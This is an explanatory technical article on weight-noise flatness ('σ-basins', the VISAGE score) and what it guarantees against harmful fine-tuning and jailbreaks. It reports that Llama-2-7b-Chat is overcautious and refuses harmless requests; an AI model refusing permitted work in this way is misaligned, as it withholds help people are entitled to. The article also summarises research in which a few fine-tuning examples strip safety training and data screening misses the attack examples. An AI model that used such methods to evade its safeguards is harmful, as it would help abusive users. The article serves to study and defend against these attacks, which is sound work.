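# Flatness under weight noise: how it is defined and what it guarantees against fine-tuning and jailbreak attacks

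## Model weights, random noise and two ways to undo safety training

A large language model produces text by performing a long calculation on its input, and the result depends on a list of numbers called the model's weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a large amount of text (pre-training) and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). Some of the fine-tuning is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for help with things like malware or fraud.

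Weight noise is a small random change to every weight at once. A model is robust to it if its test results hardly fall afterwards. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that large language models tolerate a good deal of weight noise, and that larger models tolerate more. They also gave a geometrical argument that this tolerance limits the damage any later fine-tuning can do, including fine-tuning meant to remove safety training.

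### Weights as a point in space

The weights of a model with d weights, written in order as θ = (θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_d), are a point in d-dimensional space, and training moves that point. If d were 2, the point could be plotted on a sheet of paper. For the models that matter most here, d is around 7 billion, but the arithmetic is the same.

Each point θ has a score S(θ) on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items. A judge marks each answer from the model with weights θ as 1 if it is correct or safe and 0 if it is not, and S(θ) is the average of these marks, so it lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues use four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for programming, and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, for safety. A move that ruins one score may leave the others unchanged. An attacker wants to ruin only the safety score, because a model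 that has lost its competence along with its refusals is of little use.

A loss landscape represents bad performance as height. "Loss" usually means the smooth quantity that training minimizes, but Chen and colleagues use a benchmark score, inverted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that lower values mean better performance. They plot this loss along a straight line, θ + αδ, where θ is the model's weights, δ is a fixed direction and α sets how far to move in that direction. The plot shows only one slice of the landscape, and the loss may stay nearly constant along one direction from θ but rise sharply along another.

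Distance in this space is ordinary straight-line distance, which mathematicians call Euclidean or L2 distance:

‖θ′ − θ‖ = √((θ′₁ − θ₁)² + (θ′₂ − θ₂)² + … + (θ′_d − θ_d)²)

When θ is the model before a change and θ′ is the model after it, this number is the displacement. If two weights move by 3 and 4 and the rest stay put, the displacement is 5. A large change to one weight can give the same displacement as tiny changes to billions of weights.

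### How long is a random change?

Gaussian noise adds to each weight an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Here σ is called the noise scale, and ε is the full list of random numbers. When a model has many weights, the length of ε hardly varies from draw to draw.

The squared length is a sum of d squared terms, each of which averages σ², so the sum averages dσ². Individual terms vary widely, but when d is large their deviations nearly cancel, as with the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. The standard deviation of the sum is σ²√(2d). As a fraction of the average, this is √(2/d), which shrinks towards zero as d grows, so the length is close to σ√d. Chen and colleagues give the variance of the length itself as about 1/2 at σ = 1, however large d becomes. The length therefore grows with √d while its standard deviation stays at about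 0.7σ.

For d = 7 billion and σ = 0.003, the length of the noise is √d × σ ≈ 83,666 × 0.003 ≈ 251. Chen and colleagues give 250.99. The spread around that value is about 0.002, so a thousand draws of the noise would very probably all have lengths that round to 251.0. A typical weight moves by about 0.003, and roughly two thirds of the weights move by less than that. The total displacement is large only because there are so many weights.

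Nearly all noisy copies of a model therefore lie on a thin shell at a distance of 251 from the original, and almost none are close to it.

### Changing the weights, changing the prompt

An attacker can get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse either by fine-tuning it again, which changes the weights θ, or by writing a jailbreak prompt, an input worded to get past the refusal. A jailbreak prompt changes only the input, so the displacement of θ is zero.

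Fine-tuning is also what honest users do all day, and the intention behind it matters less here than the data. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and their own experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, supply an example of each:

- Benign fine-tuning uses data like the original training data. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a further-trained version that the model's own developers released.
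- Shifted fine-tuning uses ordinary, harmless data of a different sort from the original. Here they trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers.
- Harmful fine-tuning uses data meant to remove safety behaviour. They trained on AdvBench for 10 steps.

The papers use "benign" for different kinds of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues call fine-tuning on shifted data "normal", and they point out that earlier work called it "benign". An older finding that "benign" fine-tuning erodes safety therefore concerns shifted data, and it does not contradict a claim that benign fine-tuning in the narrower sense is safe.

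### Who controls the model

What an attacker can do depends on what the attacker holds.

An open-weights model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. An attacker can fine-tune it with any data, step size and number of steps, and can start over as often as they like. They can also edit the weights directly or tamper with the model's internal activations while it runs, and the developer cannot intervene after release.

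A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has much less access to the model. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them in its own data centre, and the customer can use the result but never sees the weights. The provider can screen the uploaded data, mix in safety examples, test the tuned model before releasing it, and measure how far the weights have moved. Even so, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, judged in a policy brief that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

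This position is becoming rarer at OpenAI, which says it will restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer quotes the notice, under which existing active customers can run training jobs until that date and models they have already tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

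That leaves the user who can only write prompts. This is the position of nearly everyone who uses a chatbot, and no limit on displacement constrains such a user at all, because the weights never move. (Someone with open weights can of course write prompts too, and can use the weights to search for good ones.)

### How little it took in 2023

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) made fine-tuning a standard worry. Qi, Zeng and colleagues studied a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through the hosted service, and an open one, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful test instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5.

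| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that stress obedience, none harmful in content, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (another public instruction set), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

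The "before" figures differ between rows because Qi and colleagues used each data set's own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, both before and after training.

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama, the attack took five weight updates, whereas safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. The Alpaca and Dolly rows are in a way more troubling, because nobody in those runs was trying to weaken the model's safety. Fine-tuning on Alpaca generally did more damage with a larger step size and smaller batches than the official recipe recommends. Qi and colleagues suspect that larger, less stable updates moved the model further from its original alignment, but they did not measure how far it moved.

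Chen and colleagues mistakenly attribute the rise from 5.5% to 31.8% on Alpaca to Llama2-7B. In the original table, those figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Llama model went from 0.3% to 16.1%. The error matters for a theory about displacement because nobody outside OpenAI can measure how far GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights moved, whereas anyone can do so for Llama.

Qi and colleagues also tested defenses that a provider could use. Mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Screening the data was less effective. OpenAI's own filter on fine-tuning data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, and none of the screening tools they tried, including GPT-4, caught the ten obedience examples. An attacker with open weights would skip all of these measures.

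### Where things stand in 2026

Those models date from 2023, and researchers have since proposed dozens of defences. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning. Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other groups had hardened against attacks. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful outcome among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which grades responses from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is.

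Every one of the 21 models ended above 0.74 under its worst attack, though not all of them started near zero. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack. The attacks also worked on the five hardened models. The best of these lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 relative to the plain Llama model, but its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the plain model. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, so size alone did not protect it. All the defences were designed to preserve refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not test leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether.

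Some defences did help against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, but it had almost no effect against the full-strength attack. Protection that survives short training but fails under longer training is roughly what one would expect if safety depended on staying close to the original weights, though the number of training steps is only a rough measure of distance.

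*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) trains a model so that updates that would teach it harmful answers also wreck its general ability. Robustness to noise requires flatness in most directions, whereas this method aims for a sharp loss of ability in the harmful direction. In the paper's own tests, weak attacks produced little harm and strong attacks left the model unusable. Hossain and colleagues did not test this method, but they did test SDD, an earlier defence with a similar aim. On two of their three models, SDD left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

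### From random changes to chosen ones

Given this, the tolerance of large models to noise looks odd. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003, and they call this kind of stability a σ-basin. That noise moves the weights by about 251. Many fine-tuning runs move them much less, but the results of Qi and colleagues show that such runs are not always harmless.

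Random noise spreads over all 7 billion dimensions at once. Its displacement along any single direction chosen in advance again follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so it is typically about 0.003, out of a total length of 251. Fine-tuning puts its whole displacement into one direction, which the training data determine. A model can therefore pass the noise test on nearly every draw even though the draws barely move it in the direction an attacker would take.

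## The soft definition of a basin under Gaussian noise

To call a model tolerant of noise, one has to fix how much noise and how much loss. Chen and colleagues do so in their Definition 4.1, which already appears in an earlier version of their paper, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025). A model with weights θ has a σ-basin on a benchmark if

S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

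S(θ) is the score of the model without noise, and θ + ε is a noisy copy of the model. The smoothed score, E[S(θ + ε)], is the average score over all possible draws of the noise. N(0, σ²I) is the Gaussian noise described earlier, and the identity matrix I means that the noise on each weight is independent and has the same variance. The tolerance τ is the loss of average score that one is prepared to accept.

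On the coding benchmark HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.88 without noise and 0.80 under noise with σ = 0.003. If 0.80 is the smoothed score, the drop is 0.08, so the model has a σ-basin for coding at this noise scale with a tolerance τ of 0.1 but not 0.05. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every model meets the definition at every noise scale when τ is 1. A claim about a σ-basin is therefore meaningless without τ, σ and the benchmark.

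Nearly all Gaussian noise of a given scale has about the same length (251 for a 7-billion-weight model at σ = 0.003), so the smoothed score depends almost entirely on models at that distance from the original. The inequality therefore doesn't test the whole filled-in region that the word "basin" suggests. In principle, the score could dip at a distance of 100 and recover by 251, and the inequality would still hold at σ = 0.003. Ruling this out requires repeating the measurement at smaller noise scales.

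### From the soft version to the strict one

A strict basin is a range of noise within which the score does not fall at all. Chen and colleagues look for one by picking a random direction δ and recording the score at θ + αδ as α grows. If δ is a Gaussian draw with standard deviation 1, then αδ is one draw of noise at scale α. The curve therefore shows the score of one noisy copy of the model at each scale, whereas the soft definition averages the score over all noisy copies at that scale.

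The soft version approaches the strict one as τ shrinks, provided that noise never helps. Suppose no noisy copy ever scores higher than the original. The drop D = S(θ) − S(θ + ε) is then never negative, and its average is at most τ. Markov's inequality gives, for any size of drop t,

P(D ≥ t) ≤ τ/t

because if a larger share of the copies lost t or more, those copies alone would push the average above τ. On a benchmark with n items, marked 0 or 1, the smallest possible drop is 1/n. So the share of noisy copies that lose anything at all is at most nτ. AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With τ = 0.0001, at most 5.2% of the copies can lose even one of them, and as τ goes to 0 that share goes to 0 too. With τ = 0.01 the formula gives 5.2, or 520%, which rules out nothing, so a tolerance that sounds tight is still a long way from strictness.

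A real model can get close to τ = 0 but never reach it. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so at any scale it has a tiny chance of landing anywhere in weight space, including the vast regions where a model produces gibberish, and the average includes those draws.

The condition that noise never helps does not hold for coding. Chen and colleagues report that small noise raises the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.88 to 0.89, or one or two more of HumanEval's 164 problems solved. Gains can then cancel losses. If half the noisy copies scored 0.90 and half scored 0.86, the average drop would be zero, and the model would pass with τ = 0 even though half of its copies had got worse. The condition does hold when the model's safety score is exactly 1 before noise is added, because noise cannot raise it.

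### The safety basin of 2024

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that ten harmful examples can undo safety training. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, they added random changes to the weights of four open models (Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5). Each model stayed about as safe as before over a whole neighbourhood of its original weights, then lost its safety abruptly, almost like a step. They named this neighbourhood a "safety basin". The result was surprising because the effect of ten harmful examples might suggest that any small change to the weights makes a safety-trained model unsafe.

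Their noise differs from that of the later definition. Peng and colleagues draw a random Gaussian direction d and rescale it layer by layer, a layer being one of the successive stages of the model's calculation:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is the vector of weights in layer i, and ‖θᵢ‖ is its Euclidean norm. They then test the model at θ + αd̂. At α = 0.1, every layer moves by a tenth of its own norm, so layers with large weights get more noise than layers with small ones. The noise in Definition 4.1 has the same standard deviation in every layer. Within a single layer, a move of α is equivalent to noise with standard deviation α times the layer's root-mean-square weight. If that weight were 0.02, α = 0.15 would correspond to σ = 0.003. But the conversion factor differs between layers, so no single σ matches a given α for the whole model, and the widths of the two kinds of basin are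 not directly comparable.

At each position along a line, Peng and colleagues gave the altered model the first 80 prompts of AdvBench and computed the attack success rate, the percentage of prompts that the model did not refuse. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a crude method that gave a wrong result in at least one case. The base version of Llama 2, which has been through pre-training but not safety training, repeated its system prompt, and the detector counted this as a refusal because the prompt contains matching words. Still, the basin shape was much the same when they used LLaMAGuard 2, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and when they used a different set of harmful requests.

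Sample answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat along one random line show how the model behaves outside the basin. At α = −0.25 it correctly solves a simple sum about a company's spending, but also offers guidelines for creating and spreading computer viruses. At α = 0.25 it refuses the virus request but fails to solve the sum, answering that necessary information is missing. At α = ±0.5 it produces gibberish. The model can therefore lose its safety while remaining competent, but at the far ends of the line a "successful attack" is only gibberish that contains no refusal phrase. Peng and colleagues checked fluency separately and found that the model remained fluent up to about |α| = 0.4.

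The noisy models at −0.25 and 0.25 are on the same line and equally far from the original, but they gave opposite answers to the same dangerous request. This is also a reason not to think of a basin as a ball of fixed radius.

### VISAGE, a score for the basin

To compare models with a single number, Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). Write A(α) for the attack success rate in percent at position α along a random line. Then

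VISAGE = E[100 − A(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to A(α) < 100

They average this over three random directions, which they found gives nearly the same result as eight. A higher score means a safer model. With the system prompts that Peng and colleagues used for the comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 90.40, Llama-2-7b-Chat 85.32 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 82.04. They report two different scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, 73.26 in one table and 77.37 in another, but both are lower than the other models' scores. Without noise, the four models are hard to tell apart because their attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench prompts range from only 0.19% to 2.5%.

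Taken literally, the condition at the end of the formula drops every position at which the model has lost all its safety and averages over the rest. A model that refuses everything up to |α| = 0.1 and nothing beyond would score 100, the same as a model whose cutoff is |α| = 0.4. Without the condition, they would score 20 and 80. VISAGE therefore mostly measures the basin's depth. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and leave a measure of width to later work. Definition 4.1 does include a width, which is the largest σ at which the inequality holds for a given τ.

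A comparison of Llama-2-7b-Chat with Vicuna-7B-v1.5 is offered as evidence that VISAGE predicts the damage from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate on the 520 prompts was 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. After a hundred examples, it was 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama's rate was lower both times, as predicted, but this is weak evidence because it covers only two models, both lost nearly all their safety, and their rates differed by at most four points.

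The same Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 weights have a VISAGE score of 74.11 with the default system prompt and 20.78 without one. A basin therefore depends on the whole test setup, including the system prompt, the test items and the judge, and the function S in Definition 4.1 has to hold all of these fixed. Without a system prompt, some slightly noisy copies of Vicuna were also safer than the original, so the assumption that noise never helps can fail for safety as well as for coding.

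### Do other abilities have basins too?

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is peculiar to safety. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat on three subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, while moving its weights along one random line. The scores changed gradually, with no sudden edge, and two improved at first. Abstract algebra peaked at α = 0.2, and US foreign policy scored slightly higher at 0.15 than at 0.

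Chen and colleagues disagree, finding basins on all four of their benchmarks. In their account, pre-training creates a large basin for basic ability, and fine-tuning then creates smaller basins inside it for mathematics, coding and safety. The disagreement may come from how the benchmarks are scored. MMLU questions offer four options, so a model that guesses scores about 0.25, and a model that starts not far above that has little room to drop. Coding scores can fall to zero because broken code earns nothing.

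The raw coding scores of Qwen2.5-7B show that the model tolerates Gaussian noise in its weights, and where that tolerance ends. The lengths in the table are calculated for 7 billion weights, as before.

| Noise scale σ | Length of the noise | Coding score | Drop from 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.0055 | 460 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 | 0.88 |

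At σ = 0.003 the model has lost about an eleventh of its coding ability, so the basin isn't quite flat even there. Increasing the noise by less than a factor of two destroys most of the rest. Chen and colleagues report flat values inside the basin for the other three benchmarks. Coding seems to be the most sensitive of the four, which is unsurprising since one wrong character can make a program fail.

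They also compared models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (weights) and found that the basin grows with model size. Peng and colleagues had seen a hint of this in one pair of models, where the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider safety basin than the 7-billion one.

One has to be careful with such comparisons, because some of the apparent flatness of larger networks comes from the way researchers add the noise. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), a paper on neural networks of different widths, gives the reason. A layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W. With noise W′ on the weights, the output becomes

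(W + W′)z = Wz + W′z

so the damage is the term W′z. If the noise has a fixed total length, a wider layer spreads it over more weights, each weight changes less, and W′z shrinks. The wide network then looks flatter without having become any more tolerant of a given change per weight.

This caution applies less to Chen and colleagues, because they fix the noise per weight. Each entry of W′z is a random number with standard deviation σ‖z‖. A wider layer's input z has more entries, so if the entries keep their typical size, ‖z‖ grows and so does the disturbance. All else being equal, the test is therefore harder for a wider model. The total displacement also grows with the number of weights. At σ = 0.003, the noise has a length of about 67 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and about 537 for one with 32 billion. The caution applies more to the two Llama models, because Peng and colleagues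 tie the noise to the length of each layer. If that length grows more slowly than the square root of the number of weights, the larger model gets less noise per weight.

### Estimating the smoothed score

In practice, the smoothed score is an estimate, because no one can average over all possible noise. Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for their safety example, in which Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9.

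Clopper and Pearson's method gives a range for an unknown probability, such as the chance that a bent coin comes up heads, on the basis of repeated tosses. Here a toss consists of drawing fresh noise, picking a prompt at random and checking whether the noisy model answers it safely. The chance of success is exactly the smoothed score. Suppose k of n tosses succeed. The lower limit p is the probability that solves

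P(k or more successes in n tosses, if each succeeds with probability p) = a

where a is a small chance of error that one chooses in advance. Any true value below p would make a result as good as the observed one rarer than a. The method uses the exact probabilities for coin tosses and no bell-curve approximation, so it remains valid when nearly every toss succeeds.

When all the tosses succeed, the equation reduces to pⁿ = a. With an error probability a of 0.001, 100 successes out of 100 give a lower limit of 0.933, and 100,000 out of 100,000 give 0.99993. If 90,000 out of 100,000 succeed, the limit is about 0.897, only 0.003 below the observed share. With 100,000 samples, sampling error is therefore small compared with the tolerances that matter.

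This holds only if the tosses are independent. Making a noisy copy of a 7-billion-weight model means drawing 7 billion random numbers, so a tester may want to reuse each copy for many prompts. If each copy gets all 520 AdvBench prompts, 100,000 answers need only about 192 copies. If 1% of noisy copies were unsafe on every prompt, the tester would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of drawing none of them and reporting 100,000 safe answers, with a lower limit of 0.99993 when the true value is 0.99. To avoid this, the tester has to treat each copy as one observation or draw fresh noise for each prompt.

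### Which noise scale?

Chen and colleagues give two different values for the noise scale in the safety example. The main text and one appendix give 0.003, but the appendix on the Clopper-Pearson estimate gives 0.03. The smaller value is almost certainly correct, because it fits the reported noise length of 250.99, whereas 0.03 would give a length of about 2,510. The coding score is also already 0 at σ = 0.006, and a model that can't write working code is unlikely to keep refusing requests coherently under five times as much noise.

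A tenfold error in σ would matter a lot, because the displacement that the later guarantee covers is proportional to σ.

The strict version, in which the score does not fall at all, has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues claim strict basins at σ = 0.01, but in their own table the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B falls by 0.08 at σ = 0.003 and to zero at σ = 0.006. Some other model or benchmark might have a strict basin that wide, but the claim can't be true in general.

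### What an average can hide

Suppose a model is perfectly safe without noise and has a smoothed safety score of 0.99, so it meets the definition with τ = 0.01. Every noisy copy might fail on 1% of the prompts, or 99% of the copies might be perfectly safe while the remaining 1% comply with every harmful request. Both cases meet the definition equally well, but the difference matters a great deal to a developer who plans to release one slightly altered model. In the first case that model is certain to have a small flaw, and in the second it has a 1% chance of complying with every harmful request. Reporting the standard deviation between copies along with the average score would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and about 0.1 in the second.

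The average also runs over prompts and weights them equally. One per cent of AdvBench is about five prompts. If the noisy copies always fail on the same five, and those are the requests that could do the most harm, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the failures that safety training was meant to prevent.

More sampling does not solve every problem of this kind. If one noisy copy in a million is completely unsafe, 100,000 independent draws will miss all such copies about nine times out of ten. These copies change the smoothed score by only one part in a million, so the estimate of the average is still accurate, but it does not reveal that they exist. An attacker who can choose the change to the weights is looking for these exceptions, regardless of how rarely random noise would produce them.

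A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on AdvBench. It probably also has a wide safety basin, since it takes a lot of noise to make a model that has only ever refused give useful instructions for malware. Llama-2-7b-Chat is a milder example. It had the highest VISAGE score among the models that Peng and colleagues tested with each model's default system prompt, and they remark that it tends to be overcautious and sometimes refuses harmless requests. The obvious remedy is to also require a basin on a benchmark of usefulness, with the same σ.

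A useless model with S(θ) = 0 has a σ-basin for every σ, even with τ = 0, because its score cannot fall. The definition limits only how far the score falls from its starting value, so readers also need the starting score to interpret it.

The width of the basin also depends on how the judge scores gibberish. Peng and colleagues used a judge that checks for refusal phrases, so it marks a model as unsafe once noise reduces its output to gibberish, and the basin ends there. A judge that checks for harmful content could reasonably mark the same gibberish as safe. The safety score might then never fall, however strong the noise, and the basin would be infinitely wide for reasons unrelated to safety training.

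### Is the flat floor an artefact of 0-1 marking?

Plots of the ordinary training loss around a model usually show a smooth bowl. This loss depends on likelihood, the probability the model assigns to a reference text, which starts to change as soon as the weights move. A benchmark score instead stays flat under small weight changes, then worsens sharply. The way the benchmark is scored may create this shape.

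A made-up example shows how a score could turn a steady decline into a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop. Suppose that a model's answer to a harmful request depends on whether it begins with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the model always picks the more probable of the two. Without noise, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9975. As the noise grows, this probability falls to 0.95, then 0.7, then 0.52, but the score stays at 1 because the model still picks "Sorry". At 0.49 the model picks "Sure", and the score drops to 0.

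Long answers make the drop in score steeper. If a program consists of 100 words and symbols and the model must get every one right, 99.9% accuracy on each produces a working program about 90% of the time. At 99% accuracy, this falls to 37%, and at 95%, to less than 1%. The coding score could therefore fall from 0.80 to 0.11 because of a fairly modest decline in accuracy on each word or symbol.

Chen and colleagues reply that likelihood measures the wrong thing. When they looked at how noisy copies answered harmful requests, they found that the copies still refused, but in different words. A likelihood measure would penalize each change in wording because the original sentence has become less probable, though no user would regard the model as less safe. On this view, the flat floor is real and exists because many different texts count as the same behaviour.

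This seems right as a defence of scoring by behaviour, because safety depends on what a model does, and a rephrased refusal is still a refusal. But scoring each response 0 or 1 doesn't by itself explain the steep edge that Peng and colleagues found. If the prompts had widely spaced breaking points, the average over 80 prompts would slope down gently even with 0-1 scores. A steep edge means that most of the prompts fail at about the same distance.

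However, this reply doesn't address the "Sorry" example, where the model becomes less likely to refuse rather than refusing in different words. The score doesn't change until "Sure" becomes more probable than "Sorry". The effect also depends on how the model picks its words. Peng and colleagues used settings that always select the most probable word, whereas deployed chatbots often choose at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random selection, a 0.95 probability of "Sorry" means that one answer in twenty begins with "Sure", and part of the basin's flat floor would become a slope.

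For a model that somebody intends to fine-tune, how far it is from failing to refuse matters more than its score. A noisy copy that refuses with probability 0.52 contributes as much to E[S(θ + ε)] as one that refuses with probability 0.9975, but a much smaller change would make it stop refusing. The probability of refusing in any wording, estimated by sampling many answers to each prompt, would show this loss of margin without penalizing refusals that are only worded differently.

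## How this definition differs from other measures of flatness

Researchers were measuring the flatness of neural networks long before anyone applied the idea to safety training. Most of them wanted to explain generalization, which is how well a network does on examples outside its training data. They expected a network in a flat part of the landscape to generalize well because it doesn't depend on the exact values of its weights. One of their measures is nearly the same as the σ-basin, but others can rank two models in the opposite order from the σ-basin.

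### Average loss under noise

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a quantity called expected sharpness:

E[L(θ + ε)] − L(θ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here L is the loss on the training data. If L is the share of wrong answers, then L = 1 − S, and expected sharpness is S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)], the left side of Definition 4.1. The definition of a σ-basin therefore caps expected sharpness at τ, but measures it on a benchmark instead of the training data. Chen and colleagues describe their definition as similar to the average-case flatness of Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023).

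Expected sharpness comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomized predictor on new data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Neyshabur and colleagues give this version for Gaussian noise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

E[L_new(θ + ε)] ≤ L(θ) + {E[L(θ + ε)] − L(θ)} + 4√[(‖θ‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / m]

L_new is the error on new data, and the expression in curly brackets is the expected sharpness. The last term compares the distribution of noisy copies of the trained network with a "prior", a distribution over weights that must be fixed before seeing the data. Here the prior is a Gaussian centered at zero with the same scale as the noise. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) in this case. More noise makes the distributions overlap more, which shrinks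 the last term, but it also raises the expected sharpness.

So flatness guarantees nothing here without a limit on the size of the weights. Even with such a limit, it guarantees very little for a large language model. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02, and σ is 0.003. Then ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) is about 1.6 × 10¹¹, and the last term falls below 1 only with about 2.5 trillion independent training examples. With fewer examples, the bound is above 1 and gives no information, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

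Neyshabur and colleagues also tested sharpness by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with either true or random labels. A network can memorize random labels, but doing so doesn't help it classify new images, so a good measure should distinguish networks trained on random labels from those trained on true ones. Worst-case sharpness was higher with random labels among larger networks, but lower among smaller ones. Expected sharpness plotted against the norm of the weights worked better. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, the networks trained on random labels had larger weights.

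### The largest noise that a network tolerates

Definition 4.1 fixes the noise and asks how far the score falls. One can also fix the fall and ask how much noise it takes. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, did this for more than 10,000 image classifiers. For each network, they searched for the largest noise scale that keeps the training error at or below 0.1:

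σ* = max{σ : E[L(θ + ε)] ≤ 0.1}

Nearly all their networks had a training error below 0.01 without noise, so σ* is the largest σ at which the network has a σ-basin with τ between 0.09 and 0.1. The only real difference is that they limited the error itself, whereas Definition 4.1 limits its rise. This matters for a model that makes mistakes even without noise, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which fails 12% of the coding problems. No σ would satisfy Jiang and colleagues' condition for this model, but Definition 4.1 still applies. Chen and colleagues report coding scores of 0.80 at σ = 0.003 and 0.74 at σ = 0.0035, so with τ = 0.1 the basin ends between those two values of σ.

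Jiang and colleagues tested whether a wide basin in this sense goes with good generalization. They ranked networks by 1/σ* and by their generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. For each of seven training settings, they compared networks that differed only in that setting and computed Kendall's coefficient for the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average coefficient was 0.35, which means that flatter networks tended to generalize better. But the coefficient varied widely between settings. It was 0.76 for the learning rate (the step size) and −0.03 for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

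Later work has been more critical of these measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 of them and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) revisits the scores of the two measures that combine sharpness with the norm of the weights (0.360 for average-case sharpness and 0.398 for worst-case) and concludes that they explain little.

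None of this counts against Chen and colleagues' use of flatness. Generalization concerns new data with the weights held fixed, so any link between it and weight noise has to be found by experiment. Chen and colleagues are concerned with changes to the weights, which include weight noise. Their use of flatness is still limited, because weight noise is a very particular kind of change.

### From the average to the worst direction

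Worst-case sharpness replaces the average over noise with a maximum. Neyshabur and colleagues give the version that Keskar and colleagues had proposed shortly before:

max [L(θ + ν) − L(θ)] / (1 + L(θ)), over all ν with |νᵢ| ≤ α(|θᵢ| + 1)

Each weight may move by an amount that depends on its own size, and an imaginary opponent picks the most damaging combination of moves.

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method from Foret and colleagues (2020) that tries to keep this kind of damage small. Its objective is

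min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Solving the inner problem exactly at every training step would take too much computation, so SAM approximates the loss near θ as linear. Under this approximation, the worst move of length ρ is along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Chen and colleagues cite later analysis suggesting that, because of this approximation, SAM in practice optimizes something between worst-case and average-case sharpness.

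Average and worst case can be very far apart, and a quadratic approximation gives an idea of how far. At a minimum of a smooth loss there is no slope, so the loss nearby is roughly

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ½ εᵀHε

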